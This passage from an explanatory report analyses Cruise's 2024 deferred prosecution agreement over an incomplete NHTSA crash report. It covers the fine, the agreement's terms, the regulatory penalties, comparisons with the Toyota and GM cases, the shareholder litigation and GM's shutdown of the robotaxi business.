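News organizations described the admission differently. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* used the plain word "lying", while Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* stayed closer to the charge. "Lying" is a fair summary of the crime Cruise admitted, but it suggests that a particular person was known to have lied, and prosecutors did not identify one. In the statement that Courthouse News quoted, Cruise's president, Craig Glidden,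 promised to comply with the agreement and spoke of new leadership and "a firm commitment to transparency with our regulators", but did not discuss intent.

### Were any individuals charged?

Prosecutors did not announce charges against any individual along with the agreement. Gibson Dunn mentions none in its entry on Cruise, although it mentions charges against individuals in several other cases from 2024. For example, two people pleaded guilty in connection with bribery at the aviation company AAR, and prosecutors indicted the former chief executive of BIT Mining when they announced that company's agreement.

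An official from the transportation inspector general's office nevertheless said that the agreement held Cruise "and its employees accountable for their lack of candor". The known consequences for the employees were professional. The U.S. Attorney's Office said that the people identified as responsible, whom it did not name, no longer worked at Cruise. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the nine executives Cruise had fired included its chief legal and policy officer, who had arranged for the November report to mention the dragging.

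A deferred prosecution agreement with a company does not normally protect its employees from prosecution. The usual time limit for charging federal crimes is five years, so prosecutors would have until October 2028 to charge someone over the one-day or ten-day report.

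## What did the agreement require, was it lenient, and what followed?

Cruise agreed to pay the ordinary maximum fine for a company convicted of one felony, but it avoided a conviction and an outside monitor. Less than four weeks after prosecutors announced the agreement, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, so for most of its term so far, the agreement has applied to a company that no longer runs robotaxis.

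### The terms

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had to:

- pay a $500,000 criminal fine;
- cooperate with government investigations;
- set up a Safety Compliance Program;
- send the office annual reports on the program and on its other remedial work.

The agreement runs for three years, until November 2027. If Cruise does not meet all its obligations in that time, the office can prosecute it on the original charge. According to Lee, Cruise has paid the fine.

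According to Gibson Dunn, the agreement required "remedial, review, and audit measures" and annual self-reports in addition to the fine. Regular audits would address a weakness in Cruise's old procedure, which had let a paralegal refile a crash narrative without anyone else checking it.

Some companies in Cruise's position must also accept an independent monitor, an outside expert who checks the company's progress and reports to prosecutors. Gibson Dunn lists monitors for eBay and Raytheon in 2024, but only annual self-reporting for Cruise. Prosecutors therefore depend mainly on Cruise's own account of its progress, although the case began with an incomplete report to the government. They may have thought a monitor unnecessary because NHTSA was already supervising Cruise under the consent order.

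### Why prosecutors deferred the charge

Prosecutors said they had weighed the seriousness of the offense against Cruise's cooperation and the changes it had made. They gave Cruise credit for investigating itself thoroughly and publishing the findings, pointing out facts likely to interest the government, giving presentations and making witnesses available. They also noted that the employees identified as responsible had left and that Cruise had improved its operations.

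Cruise also shared some documents under a limited waiver of attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep communications with its lawyers confidential. A limited waiver is meant to let prosecutors see particular documents while the rest stay protected. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not ask for such waivers, so a company that offers one gives them something they could not demand.

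Cruise did not get credit for coming forward on its own. Prosecutors praised it for promptly telling them about its internal investigation, but it did so only after learning that the government had opened its own. Gibson Dunn found only two corporate settlements in 2024 that explicitly cited timely voluntary disclosure. In both, the Justice Department declined to prosecute and the company gave up its profits from the misconduct.

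Publishing the Quinn Emanuel report was also in Cruise's interest, because the company was under criminal investigation and the report concluded that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead regulators. Still, the report, which was marked "Privileged and Confidential", harshly criticized Cruise's management, and its release gave outsiders a far more detailed account of the crash reports than they would otherwise have had (Cruise, 2024).

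### Was the fine small?

Federal law limits the fine for an organization convicted of a felony to $500,000, unless the law that creates the crime sets a higher figure. Section 1519, the records law under which prosecutors charged Cruise, does not. A court can exceed $500,000 only by using an alternative formula in section 3571 of Title 18, which allows a fine of up to twice what anyone gained from the crime or twice what others lost. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a jury has to find the facts that justify the higher amount, unless the defendant admits them.

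Prosecutors would have struggled to apply that formula to Cruise. The pedestrian's injuries came from the crash, not from a report that Cruise filed the next day. Cruise kept carrying passengers for another three weeks, but NHTSA had the full video on October 3, so it would have been hard to show that a complete report would have stopped the service sooner. GM's shareholders say they lost money when the facts emerged, but it would have been hard to separate the effect of the false report from the effects of the crash, the permit suspension and the recall.

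A simpler way to get a larger fine would have been to add a second count based on the ten-day report, which repeated the omission. That would have raised the limit to $1 million. By comparison, eBay's 2024 agreement involved six felony counts over its employees' harassment of a couple who published a newsletter about the company. Gibson Dunn puts eBay's penalty at $3 million, or $500,000 per count.

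The fine was small for a company of Cruise's size, at less than 0.005% of the more than $10 billion that GM had put into Cruise. Only one of the 2024 deferred prosecution agreements in Gibson Dunn's table involved a smaller sum, the $300,000 that Brazos Urethane, a roofing company, paid over work at a federal prison site.

Prosecutors did not reduce the fine below the ordinary limit for the one count they filed, even though Cruise cooperated. Cruise's main reward for cooperating was avoiding a conviction. After a conviction, a judge could have imposed the same fine and also put the company on probation for up to five years.

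Gibson Dunn's table lists another case from that year, in which Western Sea, a company charged in Maine with falsifying records, pleaded guilty and paid $175,000. Cruise paid almost three times as much but did not have to plead guilty. The two cases may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that Cruise's agreement was more lenient in not requiring a guilty plea than in the amount Cruise had to pay.

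### Penalties from NHTSA and California

NHTSA's civil penalty of $1.5 million was three times the criminal fine. NHTSA based the consent order on its powers under the vehicle safety law, so it did not have to prove a crime.

That penalty was far below the $131.6 million cap, but it was not trivial given NHTSA's daily maximum of $26,315 per violation. At that rate, if NHTSA had counted each of the two reports as one violation, lasting from its filing until the correction on November 3, the total would have been about $1.4 million. This is a rough calculation, and NHTSA may have reached its figure another way.

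According to Products Liability Law Reporter, the consent order also required a corrective action plan for Cruise's crash reporting, periodic reports to NHTSA and quarterly meetings with the agency. The order's base term was two years, ending in September 2026, and NHTSA could extend it for a third. For those two years, the order required closer contact than the criminal agreement, under which Cruise owed prosecutors only one report a year.

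Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Cruise's chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, called the consent order "a step forward in a new chapter for Cruise". At the time, Cruise was trying to return to the road. It had resumed development work in California and was testing cars with safety drivers in Texas and Arizona.

In California, the utilities commission accused Cruise of misleading it "through omission" and of making misleading public comments about its dealings with the commission. InsideEVs' *GM's Cruise Robotaxi Unit Wants To Settle Its California Crash Probe* reported that Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. Cruise eventually paid $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

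The three penalties, all for what Cruise had failed to tell the authorities, totaled about $2.1 million. GM probably paid more than that to compensate the pedestrian for the crash, in what Bend Bulletin called a multimillion-dollar settlement.

### Why Toyota and GM paid so much more

Two earlier deferred prosecutions in the car industry involved much larger payments. In one, Toyota agreed in March 2014 to pay $1.2 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice charged it with defrauding consumers by making misleading statements in 2009 and 2010, and Toyota admitted concealing two problems that could each make a car accelerate unintentionally.

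In September 2015, GM itself agreed to forfeit $900 million over a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags while a car was moving. GM admitted that it failed to disclose the defect to consumers and NHTSA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. By then, it had acknowledged 15 deaths. GM also had to accept an independent monitor, as Toyota had the year before.

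The charges explain much of the gap. The *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2015) covered two counts against GM, concealing the defect from its regulator and wire fraud. Toyota also faced a wire fraud charge. In a fraud case, the government can seek forfeiture of the proceeds of the crime, which for a carmaker may include money from selling defective cars. The $500,000 limit on fines does not apply to that forfeiture. Prosecutors did not charge Cruise with defrauding its customers, and Cruise did not sell anything through its false report.

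GM's ignition defect killed people, and GM concealed it from NHTSA for well over a year while the cars were still on the road. Cruise's reports were wrong for a month, and NHTSA had video of the dragging before it received the first one. Cruise recalled 950 cars, while GM recalled about 2.6 million over the ignition switch. A fine near $900 million would have been disproportionate in Cruise's case, though these differences do not settle whether Cruise should have had to plead guilty.

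GM's first count is the closest precedent for what Cruise did. With the Cruise agreement, GM and a company it controlled had both admitted, within ten years, to withholding safety information from the same regulator. By 2024, Justice Department policy disfavored repeated leniency agreements with the same company. But Cruise was a separate company that had largely run itself, and GM had pressed it to correct its crash reports, so prosecutors had reasons not to treat Cruise as a repeat offender.

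### How people reacted

Martha Boersch, who headed the criminal division of the U.S. Attorney's Office, presented the case as a warning to the industry. She said companies that want to share "our roads and crosswalks" must be "fully truthful in their reports to ...". Cory LeGars of the transportation inspector general's office promised to pursue companies and individuals who "intentionally circumvent" federal regulation. Cruise's president, Craig Glidden, presented the settlement as part of the company's recovery under new leaders.

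The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objects to such agreements in general, arguing that the Justice Department should normally offer a company accused of a crime only a negotiated guilty plea or a public trial. It counted 17 corporate leniency agreements in 2024, or 18 percent of federal criminal enforcement actions against companies. The law firm Gibson Dunn counted 22 such agreements and 75 guilty pleas. By either count, most companies in federal criminal cases did not get an agreement like Cruise's.

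The deferral is easier to defend if the aim was to improve crash reporting. A guilty plea would not have given NHTSA any more information about the crash, and Cruise had already replaced the managers involved. Public Citizen's argument is stronger on deterrence, because another company could conclude that the worst outcome of a false report is a fine it can easily afford.

Dykema's webinar also covered the need to check reporting procedures for criminal risks, so it evidently thought other companies should take the risk seriously. The lawyers who approve these reports may care more about a criminal charge over an omitted sentence than about the size of the fine.

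### The investors' lawsuit

GM shareholders had already sued GM, Cruise and several executives in federal court in Michigan, alleging that the companies had exaggerated what Cruise's cars could do and misled investors about the crash. Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, gives the consolidated case number as 4:23-cv-13132.

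The investors cited the deferred prosecution agreement to support their case. Two weeks after the settlement, Chiem (2024) reported in *GM, Cruise Say DPA Has No Bearing On Securities Fraud Suit* that the companies had told the judge the agreement did not help the investors. The companies had a point, because the charge concerned a report to NHTSA and the investors had to show that someone had deceived the market. But an admission that Cruise gave a regulator a false account of the crash could help the investors argue that its public statements about it were not innocent mistakes.

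On March 28, 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar allowed part of the suit to continue. She found it plausible that Cruise and its cofounder had intentionally misdirected investors after the crash "to cover up the truth", according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025). She rejected the claim that the phrase "fully driverless" had misled investors into thinking humans had no role.

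The ruling is less favorable to Cruise than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent, but the judge did not find that anyone had lied. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The ruling also concerned statements to investors, not the crash report.

In February 2026 Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. Those claims concerned statements that Cruise's technology was ready for a commercial taxi service. GM and its officers had not made the statements, and the investors had conceded that they were suing each defendant only over its own words, so the dismissal did not decide whether the statements were true.

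The investors' case against Cruise continued. At the end of May 2026 they asked Kumar to let them sue on behalf of a class of shareholders, according to Law360's running list of stories on the case, *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*. By early September Cruise was opposing that request and arguing that the lead investors had no standing to sue, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*.

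The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had also been looking into the matter since at least January 2024. It has not announced a case against Cruise or GM over the crash. The SEC often closes inquiries without announcing it, so its silence is hard to interpret.

### GM closes the robotaxi business

On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It said it would combine Cruise's technical staff with its own teams working on driver assistance for privately owned cars. In February 2025, GM took full control of Cruise and cut about half the remaining staff. The chief executive and Kenner, the chief safety officer, were among those who left.

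The agreement is unlikely to have caused the closure. Cruise had already cost GM billions and would have needed years of further spending even without the crash, so a $500,000 fine made little difference. The crash and Cruise's handling of it did far more damage, because they took its driverless cars off the road for over a year and led to the departure of much of its leadership.

The closure removed much of what the agreement was meant to supervise. Prosecutors had designed the Safety Compliance Program for a company that was preparing to carry passengers again. Cruise no longer has a robotaxi fleet with crashes to report, and it lost its chief safety officer within three months of the settlement. GM still has to report crashes under the Standing General Order, but in its own name.

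Cruise's filings in the Michigan lawsuit show that it still exists as a legal entity, so it remains responsible for its duties under the agreement. In practice GM, as its owner, decides who carries them out. Justice Department agreements often bind any company that takes over the defendant's business, but prosecutors did not mention such a clause when they announced this one. Gibson Dunn found nine corporate settlements from 2024 in which a parent company that was not a defendant also signed and usually took on duties of its own. Its entry on Cruise does not mention GM doing so.

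### Is the charge still pending?

As of early December 2026, there was no public report that prosecutors had accused Cruise of breaching the agreement, asked the court to dismiss the charge or ended the agreement early. The charge is therefore probably still pending, with about eleven months of the term left.

The agreement could end early. In August 2026, a federal court in Connecticut dismissed the charge against Freepoint Commodities, a trading firm accused of bribery, almost four months before its three-year agreement was due to expire. The Justice Department had requested the dismissal, according to Willkie's *DOJ requests early dismissal of Freepoint DPA* (2026), and the court granted it with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot file the same charge again. Cruise could make a similar case for release because it no longer runs the business that the agreement was meant to reform.
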